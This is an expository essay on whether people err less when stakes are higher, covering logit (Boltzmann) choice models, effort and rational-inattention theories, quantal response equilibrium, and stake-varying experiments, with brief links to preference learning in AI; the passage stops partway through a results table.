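# Do people make fewer errors when the stakes are higher?

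## How noisy-choice models link errors to stakes

People sometimes choose an option that is worse by their own standards. Economists and psychologists describe this with noisy-choice models, in which a person puts a value on each option and usually, but not always, takes the one with the highest value. In the most common of these models, an error becomes less likely the more value the person would lose by making it. For example, someone may easily take the slower of two bus routes when the difference is a minute, but should hardly ever do so when it is an hour. Whether people really behave this way is an empirical question.

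Economists use noisy-choice models to infer people's preferences from what they buy, and then judge policies by those preferences. If people rarely make errors when the stakes are high, they get their large decisions about right and a government has little to correct. But if errors are equally common at high and low stakes, most of the harm comes from large decisions, such as those about pensions and mortgages. Sin taxes, mandates and "nudges" all assume that someone can identify the choices that need correcting. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) finds that this is harder than the policy debate suggests.

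AI researchers have adopted the same models. A system that learns people's goals from their choices must assume something about how people make mistakes, or it will treat every mistake as intended. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, surveyed methods for learning goals this way and found that one formula could cover nearly all of them, whether the person compares two robot behaviours, demonstrates a task or switches the robot off. If that formula is wrong about how stakes affect errors, a system built on it will misjudge how much to trust people's choices when the stakes are highest.

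### The formula and where it comes from

For a choice between two options the formula is

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

The payoff gap is the difference in value between the better option and the worse one, which is also the value lost by choosing wrongly. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly value governs choice. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows without limit the probability of picking the better one approaches 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning and calls it Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. Economists call it "logit" and programmers call it "softmax". Some authors use the temperature, which is one divided by β, so a higher number means more noise.

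When β is 1, a person errs 27% of the time if the gap is 1, 12% if it is 2, and 0.7% if it is 5. An error at a gap of 5 loses two and a half times as much as an error at a gap of 2, but is about eighteen times less frequent. The average loss per choice, which is the loss from an error multiplied by its frequency, is 0.27, 0.24 and 0.03 at the three gaps, and it peaks at about 0.28 when the gap is near 1.3. People who fit the Boltzmann model therefore lose very little through large mistakes, and most of their losses come from medium-sized ones.

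The formula follows from a random-utility model, in which a random disturbance is added to the value of each option and the person takes whichever option then comes out higher. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (Talebi, 2024) gives a short proof. The disturbances, e₁ for the better option and e₂ for the worse one, both follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The person picks the better option whenever e₂ is smaller than e₁ plus the gap. If e₁ equals x, the chance of a correct choice is therefore exp(−e^(−(x + gap))). The overall chance is the average of this over every possible x, weighted by the Gumbel density, e^(−x) × exp(−e^(−x)). Combining the exponentials and writing t for e^(−x) turns the average into the integral of exp(−tS) over t from zero to infinity, where S = 1 + exp(−gap). That integral is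 1/S, which is the formula with β = 1. The same steps give the general version when the disturbances have a variance of π²/(6β²).

Little of this depends on the Gumbel distribution, whose main advantage is that it makes the algebra tractable. With another distribution, such as the normal, errors still become rarer as the payoff gap widens, provided the disturbances keep the same spread whatever the stakes. The result depends mostly on that constant spread. If the spread grew in proportion to the payoffs, the link between how much an error loses and how often it occurs would disappear. Constant spread is an assumption about people that the derivation cannot establish.

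Other assumptions lead to the same formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who is content to come within some margin of the best result on average, and who is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. The wider the margin, the lower β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another justification, in which a person has to use energy to find out which option is best. In that case, there is no obvious reason for β to stay fixed. A person who can choose more accurately by trying harder may well do so when more depends on the choice, and errors would then fall faster with stakes than a constant β implies.

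### Payoff gap, payoff scale and irreversibility

"High stakes" can mean at least three things, and the Boltzmann model speaks directly to only one of them, the payoff gap.

People also call the stakes high when all the sums involved are large. The payoff scale is the factor that multiplies every payoff in a choice, so at ten times the scale, a choice between $10 and $20 becomes a choice between $100 and $200. The formula has no separate term for scale, which matters only if it changes the gap, and large sums can have a small gap between them. Talebi notes that adding the same constant to the value of every option leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a dollar is always worth the same to the chooser, then a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000,010 should produce exactly as many errors as one between $10 and $20. Only $10 depends on the first choice, since the person gets at least $1,000,000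 either way, though most people would consider it the more important of the two.

Irreversibility can also raise the stakes of a choice. Suppose the worse of two phone contracts costs $5 a month more than the better one. An error costs $5 if the customer can switch after a month, but $120 if the contract runs for two years. An analyst can include this in the formula by counting all the later consequences of a choice in its value. Jeon and colleagues describe a variant that does so, in which the person weighs each action by its long-run value. Irreversibility then widens the payoff gap, and errors become rarer. The model does not include any special care that people might take over a step because they cannot take it back. It gives the same error rate for two choices with the same long-run gap, even if one is final and the other can be corrected.

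### Why a test must compare payoff levels

Whether scaling up all the payoffs reduces errors depends on how utility, the value a person attaches to money, grows with the amount. One example is a choice between $2 and $1, with β equal to 1.

If utility is linear, so that each dollar adds one unit, the utility gap between the options is 1 and the error rate is 27%. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten raises the gap to 10 and reduces the error rate to about one in 22,000.

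If utility is the logarithm of the sum of money, the utility gap between $2 and $1 is ln 2 − ln 1, or about 0.69, and the person errs one time in three. The gap and the error rate are the same for $20 against $10, or $2 million against $1 million, because the gap depends only on the ratio of the two sums. If utility flattens more gently, as a square root does, multiplying both sums by ten cuts errors from 40% to 21%.

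The logarithmic result holds only when the person takes the logarithm of the prize alone. Someone with $50,000 in savings who takes the logarithm of total wealth will value small prizes almost linearly, so multiplying those prizes by ten makes the gap almost ten times as large. The same curve therefore yields different predictions depending on whether people think of a prize by itself or as an addition to what they own.

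Another difficulty is that utility has no natural unit. Suppose a researcher sees people take the worse option 27% of the time. A gap of 1 between the options' utilities with β = 1 fits this perfectly, and so does a gap of 10 with β = 0.1. Multiplying all the values and all the disturbances by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so, as Talebi shows, the data determine only the product of β and the weights in the utility function. Most analysts set one of the two to a convenient value. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026), a statistical treatment of the same choice model, holds the noise constant instead of estimating it, so the size of the noise has meaning only relative to how the analyst has scaled utility.

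This does no harm for many purposes, but it matters when someone applies an estimate from one setting to another. In *Derivation of the logit model*, a teaching note, Bierlaire warns that the scale parameter exists even though the data cannot identify it, and that this is particularly important to remember when applying the model in a specific context. Fitting β on choices worth a few cents and then using it to predict choices worth a year's salary assumes that the noise stays the same as the payoffs grow, which is the point in dispute.

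A proper test must therefore observe people at more than one payoff level, but even then the result can be ambiguous. If errors are just as common when payoffs are ten times larger, utility may be logarithmic and β constant, or utility may be linear and β a tenth as large. Both explanations fit equally well, so a researcher needs separate evidence about the shape of utility to choose between them.

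### Noise, bias and lapses

The errors described so far are random noise, so someone who makes one might get the same choice right the next time. Two other kinds of error respond to stakes quite differently.

A bias distorts perceived value in the same direction each time, so when it makes the worse option look better, following perceived value more closely produces more errors. For example, a buyer who overlooks a fee might overrate the worse of two products by 3 units when the better one is actually worth 2 more. The worse product then seems to be worth 1 more, and with β = 1 the buyer chooses wrongly 73% of the time. If β rises to 2, the buyer follows perceived value more closely and the error rate rises to 88%. Higher stakes would help here only if they led the buyer to notice the fee.

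Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the Boltzmann model in general because adding random noise to an otherwise rational chooser does not reproduce systematic errors such as framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities. The objection seems right, but it does not settle how large a part noise plays in any particular setting.

A lapse is a random response, whatever the payoff gap, made for example because the person was looking elsewhere or pressed the wrong key. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for lapses when they trained AI systems on human judgements. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. The researchers fitted the two-option formula to the answers but added a 10% chance that the rater answered at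 random, because they thought human error "doesn't decay to 0" as the difference between the clips becomes extreme. They assumed the 10% figure rather than estimating it.

A random answer to a two-way question is wrong half the time, so a lapse rate of 10% puts a floor of 5% under the error rate. The effect is slight when the gap is small and overwhelming when it is large:

| Payoff gap | Error rate, β = 1 | Error rate with 10% lapses | Average loss, β = 1 | Average loss with 10% lapses |
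|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

A researcher would need a great many observations to distinguish the models with and without lapses at a gap of 1, but by a gap of 10 their average losses differ a thousandfold. With lapses, the average loss dips slightly at middling gaps, then rises without limit beyond a gap of about 4, so errors do the most damage in the largest decisions. A lapse rate that seems like a minor technical detail in low-stakes experiments can therefore account for almost all of the average loss in high-stakes choices.

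### When does a choice count as an error?

All of this assumes that errors can be recognised, but often they can't be. A person who turns down a favourable bet may have miscalculated or may dislike risk. Researchers have several ways of deciding whether a choice was an error, and each has its own weakness.

The cleanest way to identify errors is to set a task with an objectively right answer. Bernheim and colleagues did this in an experiment with 999 people recruited online. Some tasks were real gambles, such as a choice between a sure amount and a given chance of $30. Others were riskless versions that presented the same numbers as a calculation, so that both options paid a fixed amount and one paid more. In the riskless tasks, people chose the smaller amount 24% of the time. The rate was 11% among those who first had to fill in a table showing what each option paid.

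Such tasks suit a test of stakes because the researcher knows exactly what each error cost. The two amounts differed by a dollar at most, and each participant had a one-in-five chance of a bonus based on one of twenty tasks, so a wrong choice cost about a cent on average. The weakness of these tasks is that most decisions outside the laboratory have no known correct answer. Some wrong answers also come from misreading the task. In 12% of the riskless tasks, people's own tables showed that they had mistaken a fixed payment for a gamble, and those people chose the smaller amount 35% of the time.

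Choosing a dominated option is close to a clear error, because another available option is better whatever happens and whatever the person's tastes. Real choices seldom include a dominated option, however, and researchers often extend the idea to gambles, where it is less conclusive. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, discuss two lotteries that both offer a 20% chance of €30. The first adds a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance, so the first pays 36 cents more on average. But the draw that wins €30 in the second lottery pays nothing in the first, so someone who fears the regret of missing that prize has a reason to choose the second. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries at different payoffs, 42% of participants chose the second.

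When the right choice depends on a person's tastes, a researcher can look for inconsistent choices instead. Bernheim and colleagues had 1,614 cases in which one person chose twice between the same gamble and a sure sum, with the sure sum slightly higher one time than the other. In 6% of these cases, the person gambled when the sure sum was higher and took the sure sum when it was lower. Those choices are inconsistent, but a researcher can't tell from them which one was the error. The person may also have been almost indifferent, in which case neither choice made them much worse off. This test also misses errors that people repeat, such as misreading a contract the same way every time.

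Economists with large sets of data more often fit a utility function and treat any departure from it as error. This works for any kind of choice, but its accuracy depends on the fitted function. In the experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, people took the sure sum over the gamble in 74% of the relevant tasks, where somebody who cared only about the average payoff would have done so in half. Much of that difference counts as error if the utility function is linear, but as taste if it is curved. Talebi points out that a model estimated on real choices can't be checked against a known truth, so a poor fit may reflect the model, the sample or the people. This is a serious problem for the study of stakes, because people may grow more cautious as the sums grow, and a researcher who has fitted the wrong curve will record their caution as a rising error rate.

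The remaining approach is to ask the people themselves. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants whether they wanted their choices to obey certain consistency rules (axioms), such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C". About 85% did. After participants chose between lotteries, the researchers showed them where their choices had broken a rule they had endorsed. In 47% of these cases, people changed their choices to fit the rule, which suggests that they saw the original choice as a mistake. In 13% they gave up the rule, and in just over a third they left the contradiction unresolved.

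These figures have not held up well under other designs. Herweg and colleagues dropped the deliberately absurd rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck had included for comparison, used lotteries that people might have reasons to choose "wrongly", and let everyone revise, including those who had never endorsed the rule. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms.

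Bernheim and colleagues tried three quicker ways to spot a bad choice, without an answer key or a long interview. Checking whether people understood the options worked reasonably well, but it missed about a quarter of the objective errors. The other two methods contradicted each other. People avoided the "risky" option even in riskless tasks, where avoiding it was sometimes plainly wrong, so by analogy their caution over real gambles also looked like a mistake. But people who reported low confidence in their choices were less cautious, which made the lack of caution look like the mistake. Neither signal was sound. The caution in riskless tasks faded once the instructions stressed that no risk was involved. And when people explained their low confidence about a gamble, they most often said that the option they had chosen might turn out badly, which is true of any gamble, even a well-chosen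 one.

Bernheim and colleagues also prefer to call a choice "improvable" where others would say "mistaken". Someone who uses a rough shortcut to save mental effort may be acting sensibly, even if working the problem out fully would lead to a better choice. The distinction matters a good deal when the stakes are low. If an error costs a cent, a person who skips the arithmetic has hardly made a mistake, and a high error rate in such a task is weak evidence of what the same person would do with a month's pay.

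## The case that people err less when errors cost more

The main reason to expect fewer errors when stakes are high is that checking a decision takes time and concentration, so it is worth doing only if a mistake would be serious enough. Smith and Walker (1993) built a model of laboratory behaviour on this idea in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*. In their model, people weigh the money they gain from a more accurate decision against the effort it takes.

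### Weighing effort against error

In the version of that paper collected in *Bargaining and Market Behavior*, Smith (2000) defines an error as the difference between the decision someone makes and the one they would make if deciding took no effort.

A simple version of the model shows how it works. Suppose a person has to choose a number, such as a price or a bid, and misses the best one by a random amount with variance V. Most payoff curves are rounded at the top like a hill, so the loss grows with the square of the miss. The average loss is then λkV, where λ is the payoff scale and k measures how steeply the hill falls away. Suppose also that z units of effort bring the variance down to s/z, and that each unit of effort costs the person c. The person picks z to make the total cost as small as possible:

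total cost = λks/z + cz

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = √(λks/c), so the variance is √(sc/(λk)). Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 makes the person try ten times as hard and cuts the variance to a tenth. But a miss of a given size now costs a hundred times as much, so the average amount lost to error rises tenfold, although it falls as a share of the payoffs.

These figures depend on how quickly effort removes error. If each extra unit of effort removes a fixed proportion of the remaining variance, the variance in the same calculation falls a hundredfold, and the average loss is the same at any stakes. Both versions predict a weaker effect than the two-option Boltzmann model with a constant β, in which the average loss almost disappears once the payoff gap is wide enough.

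Smith and Walker then reviewed 31 experimental studies that compared different rewards. In almost all of them, higher rewards reduced the scatter of people's choices around the predicted outcome. In several, the average choice also moved closer to the prediction. Higher rewards therefore seem to reduce noise quite reliably, but bias only sometimes. In a 1960 bargaining experiment, for example, Siegel and Fouraker widened the payoff gap between the quantity that theory predicted and the quantities on either side of it. *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1992) reports that the outcomes became much less scattered, although the theory's prediction had held up at the smaller gap too.

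### Errors that cost only a few cents

If people save their effort for decisions that matter, they may make many of their errors in laboratory experiments because those errors cost them too little to be worth avoiding. Harrison (1989) made this argument about auctions, in the article that Cox and colleagues commented on.

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. In experiments, the experimenter privately tells each participant what the object is worth to them and pays the winner that value minus the bid. A higher bid wins more often but earns less when it wins. Suppose there are four bidders, with values equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10. If the others bid three-quarters of their values, someone who cares only about average earnings should do the same. Participants consistently bid more than this.

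Economists had measured these errors by how far the bids were from the predicted ones. Harrison thought it more natural to measure them by how much expected payoff the bidders gave up, which can be far less. In the example above, a bidder with a value of $8 should bid $6, which earns $1.02 on average. Bidding $6.50 instead earns only about 5 cents less. For a bidder with a value of $4, bidding 50 cents too much costs just over a cent. Because expected payoff changes so little near the best bid, Harrison concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple theory of bidding. Harrison applied a similar standard elsewhere to well-known experimental evidence against expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, and found most of it uninformative or unconvincing.

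Cox and colleagues, whose experiments Harrison had criticised, replied that the losses were larger than this suggested. Harrison had reported only the median loss, which can hide a few large ones. The median bid in an auction hardly ever wins, so changing it makes little difference to anyone's earnings. In one series of their experiments, participants earned an average of $22.48 per session, when the bids that the simple theory recommends would have earned $48.42. In a session with higher payoffs, the shortfall was about $77. With five bidders and twenty rounds, that is about 77 cents per bid, which is well above a few cents but still not much money.

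A more direct test is to raise the payoffs and see whether the overbidding stops. Smith and Walker (1993) did this in a second paper, *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, multiplying the normal payoffs by 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20. A participant who bid according to the simple theory could earn up to $250. The bids became significantly less scattered as the payoffs rose, which fits the effort model. But the participants kept overbidding, and if anything bid slightly more, though the increase was not statistically significant. Holt and Laury, who studied risk aversion at different payoff levels, thought this result gave little support to the idea that noise explains overbidding.

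Harrison therefore seems to have been right that small payoffs leave room for careless bidding, but wrong if he meant that carelessness explains why bids are too high on average. Cox and colleagues favored risk aversion as the explanation. A cautious bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning, and under the form of risk aversion they assumed, the best bid stays the same when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number. By that explanation, the high bids reflected bidders' attitudes to risk and were not errors that larger payoffs could correct.

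Researchers also can't keep blaming small payoffs whenever a prediction fails. In *Method in Experiment*, Smith (2002) imagines an experimenter who responds to this complaint by repeating the experiment with larger payoffs. If the prediction fails again, the critic can ask for still larger ones, and nothing could refute the theory. If the prediction succeeds at some payoff level, that is little evidence for the theory, because a theory in which people always take the best option predicts the same choice for a cent as for a thousand dollars. Smith has no doubt that payoffs can matter, and infers that higher payoffs must help people overcome some obstacle, most naturally the effort of thinking. But in Smith's view, no theory could predict which situations would be sensitive to payoffs, or at what level. The effort model has the same weakness unless someone measures how much people dislike effort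 and how much accuracy they gain from it.

### Paying for information

The theory of rational inattention defines the effort of thinking more precisely, as the effort of acquiring information. People can learn as much as they like about their options, but learning takes time and attention. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that if each unit of information takes the same effort to acquire, people's choices follow the logit formula.

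The two-option case takes only a few lines. Suppose the person knows that one option is better by a certain gap, but has no idea which one it is. The person decides how much to find out, and so chooses the probability q of getting the answer right. Guessing gives q = 1/2 and requires no information. Information theory measures the amount needed to reach a higher q as

ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

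which rises from zero for a guess to ln 2 for certainty. If each unit costs κ, the person maximises q × gap minus κ times this amount. Setting the derivative to zero gives gap = κ ln(q/(1 − q)), which rearranges to

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/κ))

This is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1/κ. The noise in a person's choices therefore reflects the price of information.

The result also explains how β can stay fixed even though people try harder when more depends on the choice. With κ at $1, someone facing a gap of $1 acquires 16% of the information needed to be certain, and someone facing a gap of $5 acquires 94%. The formula already includes this extra attention, so β changes only if the price of information changes, as it might when a person is tired. If each further unit of information costs more than the last, errors still become rarer as the gap widens, but more slowly than the formula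 implies.

If a person starts with a favourite, the general formula gives that option extra weight, and when the stakes are low enough, the person takes it without examining any of the options. A shopper may therefore buy the same brand of soap for years when a better one is on the same shelf, yet compare cars carefully.

Researchers can test the theory by giving people the same kind of problem with different rewards for a correct answer and recording how often they get it right. Belzil and Jagelka (2025) provide related evidence from a large experimental dataset in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*. They found that the noise in people's decisions responded to both the costs and the benefits of effort, as their model predicted. A researcher who ignores changes in effort when estimating preferences may therefore mistake them for differences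 in taste.

### When other people make errors too

In a game, the value of each option depends on what the other players do, and they may make mistakes too. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which every player responds as well as possible to the others. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) replaced perfect responses with noisy ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones, so mistakes that lower their payoff more are rarer. Each player also correctly anticipates how often the others make each choice.

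An example adapted from *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), an introduction to the theory, shows how the two conditions fit together. Two players each choose between two locations. The quiet location always pays $5. The popular location pays $16.67, minus $10 times the probability that the other player goes there too. It pays at least $6.67, so a player who never made mistakes would always choose it.

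Suppose both players follow the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1 per dollar. A player who expected the other always to go to the popular location would see a gap of $1.67 and err 16% of the time. But the other player also errs, so the popular location is less crowded and more attractive. The players' expectations about each other are correct when each goes there 92% of the time. The gap is then $2.46 and the error rate is 8%. If all the payoffs are a tenth as large, the error rate is 37%. Raising the stakes reduces errors here, as it does for someone choosing alone, but the size of the effect also depends on the other player's errors.

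McKelvey and Palfrey fitted quantal response equilibrium to data from a variety of experiments. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that a good fit shows very little, since the theory in its most general form can reproduce any pattern of behaviour. Goeree and colleagues accept this for the general form, where the random disturbance may favour one option over another. They reply that applied work almost always assumes independent disturbances with the same distribution for every option. Under that assumption, a player facing two options can never choose the worse one more than half the time. Researchers also normally use the same noise model for every version of an experiment, which restricts the theory further. The reply is convincing, but it means that much of the theory's predictive power comes from assuming that noise stays the same when payoffs change.

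The centipede game offers a rough test of whether larger payoffs reduce errors. In a version Goeree and colleagues describe, the first player can take $4 and leave $1 for the other, or pass. The second player can then take $8 and leave $2, or pass, and so on for a known number of rounds. Taking pays more in the last round, so it also pays more in the round before, and so on back to the first. The first player should therefore take immediately, but fewer than 10% do so in ordinary experiments. When Parco, Rapoport and Stein offered potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, players took more often, though taking at the first opportunity was still not the norm.

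The direction of the effect fits the theory, but passing may not be a mistake. A player who passes $4 loses $2 if the other player then takes, and may gain much more if the other player passes. Passing can be the best choice for someone who expects the other to pass, and a generous player may pass because they like to see the total grow. Higher stakes could change players' expectations or their generosity without making anyone more accurate.

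The objection is stronger for the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, yet people often refuse low ones. Andersen and colleagues found in 2011 that behaviour moves closer to this prediction at very high stakes. But someone who refuses $1 out of $10 may be willing to pay a dollar to punish an unfair offer. The same person might accept $100 out of $1,000 because punishing the proposer would now cost $100. Both choices could be what the person wants. We can therefore learn little about error from ultimatum games unless researchers measure the taste for fairness separately.

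### An experiment that varied each player's stakes

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020) designed a cleaner test in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, which they extended with new data in 2026. They recruited 1,714 people online, and each played one of two games once for money. The numbers in the games were percentage chances of winning a prize. The prize was $22 in the high-stakes groups and $2.50 in the low-stakes groups, and anyone who didn't win got $2, so the amount at stake was $20 or 50 cents. The numbers in each game were the same at both stakes. Since there was only one prize, the best choice did not depend on a player's attitude to risk.

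This was the simpler game. Each row gives a player's chance of winning, in per cent, against each choice by the opponent:

| Own choice | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

C and D are both dominated, since B gives a better chance whatever the opponent does. A player who realises that the opponent will also avoid C and D should choose A, which is the equilibrium choice. In the harder game, a few of the numbers were different, so that only D was dominated and reaching A took three steps of this reasoning.

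If both players' stakes had risen together, a player might have chosen better either because they had more to gain or because they expected a more careful opponent. To separate these effects, the researchers drew opponents from other groups. For instance, a high-stakes player could face a low-stakes player who was playing against another low-stakes player, so the first player's prize did not affect how the opponent behaved. Participants also estimated how likely the opponent was to make each choice, and could earn money for accuracy.

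Players with more to gain made better choices in both games:

| Effect of higher stakes for the player | Simpler game | Harder game |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated choices | 13 points fewer | 5 points fewer |
| Equilibrium choice | 20 points more | No significant change |
| Best choice given the player's stated beliefs | 21 points more | 16 points more |
| Time taken | About 45% longer | About 45% longer |

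When the stakes were higher, dominated choices fell from about 27% to 15% in the simpler game and from about 11% to 6% in the harder one. But only around 15% of players in the harder game chose A at either level of stakes. More money helped people avoid clearly bad options but didn't help them complete the third step of reasoning. Players who took longer tended to choose better, although this is only a correlation, and time is an imperfect measure of effort.

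Players with higher stakes also thought more carefully about their opponents. They expected opponents to make fewer dominated choices, and their predictions were generally more accurate. The opponent's stakes influenced players' choices much less than their own stakes did. Players expected opponents with more to gain to choose dominated options less often, but they underestimated the change. When both players in the simpler game had high stakes, opponents chose A 57% of the time, while players on average estimated 34%. When both had low stakes, opponents chose A 32% of the time, and players estimated 27%.

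This fits only part of quantal response equilibrium. Players more often chose options that looked better given their own stated beliefs, but the pattern broke down when Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves ranked the options by how well they actually did against the opponents. A logit model based on stated beliefs had an average squared error more than 40% lower than one based on opponents' true behaviour. So players made costly mistakes less often, but they failed to anticipate each other's mistakes correctly, which the equilibrium also requires them to do.

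A preference for fairness does not easily explain the results. Players could not reward or punish the person whose choice determined their own chances, because their choices did not affect that person. Low-stakes players chose no worse when their opponent was playing for $20 than when their opponent also had little to gain, which suggests that annoyance at the unequal prizes did not make them stop trying. The effects were also broadly similar in the 2020 and 2026 samples, even though the later instructions emphasized the prizes less.

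The experiment is good evidence that higher stakes reduce errors, but the reduction was much smaller than a Boltzmann model with a fixed β implies. When both players in the simpler game had low stakes, participants chose B 2.3 times as often as C, although C was worse by at least 10 percentage points, worth 5 cents. At high stakes, those 10 points were worth $2. If β per dollar had stayed the same, the odds of B over C would have been raised to roughly the fortieth power, and hardly anyone would have chosen C. Instead, participants chose B 3.2 times as often as C. Curved utility doesn't explain the difference, because even if people valued the payment logarithmically, the larger prize would have raised the stakes about elevenfold and the odds would have been thousands to one.

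Effort also rose less than the first version of the effort model above predicts. In that model, people would try more than six times as hard for forty times the money, but these participants spent only about 45% longer. Some of them may have misread the table or answered at random whatever the prize, and such lapses would lead some people to choose C at any stakes. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves note, citing work by Caplin and colleagues and by Enke and colleagues, that people also take longer on individual tasks when they are paid more, but how much better they do depends on how complex the task is.

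## The case that higher stakes buy effort but little accuracy

In the harder of those two games, players with more at stake thought longer but were no better at finding the equilibrium choice. Many psychologists would expect this. People try harder when a decision matters more, but the extra effort helps only if it leads towards the right answer. Adding up a column of figures twice will probably catch a slip in the arithmetic, but it won't help someone who has misunderstood which figures to include.

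The effort model can allow for this. Suppose that effort reduces the variance of people's choices, V, as before, but that the choices centre on a point at a distance b from the best one, and effort does nothing to this bias. The average loss is then

λk(b² + V)

where λ is again the payoff scale and k the steepness of the payoff curve. The bias doesn't change how much effort is worth making, so multiplying the payoffs by 100 still cuts V to a tenth. If b² and V were equal to begin with, the average squared miss falls by 45%, and even unlimited stakes could not cut it by more than half. The average loss rises 55-fold, compared with tenfold for someone without the bias, and 91% of it now comes from the bias.

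### Skill as capital and effort as labour

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments in which researchers varied how much people could earn by doing well. Smith and Walker had explained such results by effort alone. Camerer and Hogarth compared effort to labour and added "cognitive capital", meaning the skills, rules of thumb and methods that a person brings to a task. A good method can save effort. For example, someone looking for the cheapest route through a network can avoid most of the work of comparing every possible route if they know how to calculate backwards from the destination. But more effort can't always make up for lacking the right method, because many problems are practically impossible without it. People usually take days or years to acquire methods, far longer than the hour or two an experiment lasts.

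Higher pay should therefore help little on very easy tasks, which people already do well, or on very hard ones, which they don't know how to do. It should help most on moderately difficult ones. In one experiment, people studied a list of 28 accounting checks. Those who earned money for correct answers spent about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for the rest. When they only had to recognise the items on a new list, the two groups scored almost the same (16.3 and 15.8).

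Camerer and Hogarth's counts for several kinds of task show how mixed the results were:

| Task | Higher pay helped | No effect | Higher pay hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Remembering items | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Judging probabilities | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Solving problems | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicting from several clues | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Pay can make people do worse when their effort goes into the wrong method. Glucksberg tested this in 1962 with a puzzle that people solve by noticing an unusual use for an ordinary object. When the fastest could win cash prizes, fewer people solved it (16 instead of 22), and they took 11.1 minutes on average instead of 7.4. When a visual clue made the solution easier to see, the prizes helped people solve it more often and faster. In another experiment, participants predicted which students would win honours and were given a formula that was right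 70% of the time. Those paid for accuracy relied on the formula less and made slightly worse predictions.

In the 74 experiments Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, the most common result was that higher pay did not change average performance, though it often made answers less scattered. Most improvements came from paying people something instead of nothing, and few came from raising an existing payment. They also found no replicated case in which people violated a theory of rational choice at low stakes, in a way a rival theory predicted, but followed the rational theory at high stakes.

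They described their review as informal. They included studies they happened to know of and others they found by searching four leading economics journals, and they counted results without combining them statistically. In such a count, a small study that misses a real effect is treated the same as a large one that rules one out. Few of the experiments had offered very large sums.

### A month's income for a right answer

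Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) filled much of that gap in *Cognitive Biases* with an experiment in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer students more than a month's income for a correct answer. The 1,236 participants first answered two questions with no bonus. They then answered two questions of a different type for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130). The median student's income was 12,000 shillings a month. The researchers chose one of the two bonus questions at random and paid the bonus if the answer was correct.

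Every question had a correct answer and a well-known wrong one. In the mammography problem, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Students had to give the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer.

Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. Only 8 of the 103 positive tests therefore come from women with cancer:

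(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

People usually give a much higher figure, typically 80%, which ignores how rare the disease is. This mistake is called base-rate neglect. A student who makes it can reread the question many times and still answer 80%. More effort helps only if it leads the student to consider the healthy women who test positive.

Some students saw this problem as percentages and others as numbers of women, with a diagram. The researchers also used two versions of a card puzzle. In the abstract version, a friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other, and the visible sides show 3, 8, green and brown. The student has to turn over only the cards that could disprove the claim, which are the 8 and the brown one. In the familiar version, which has the same logic, the student has to decide which customers in a bar to check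 for under-age drinking. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

Students spent about 39% longer on each question when the bonus was 13,000 shillings, but their answers hardly improved:

| Task | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus | Largest gain within the 95% confidence interval | Extra time |
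|---|---|---|---|---|
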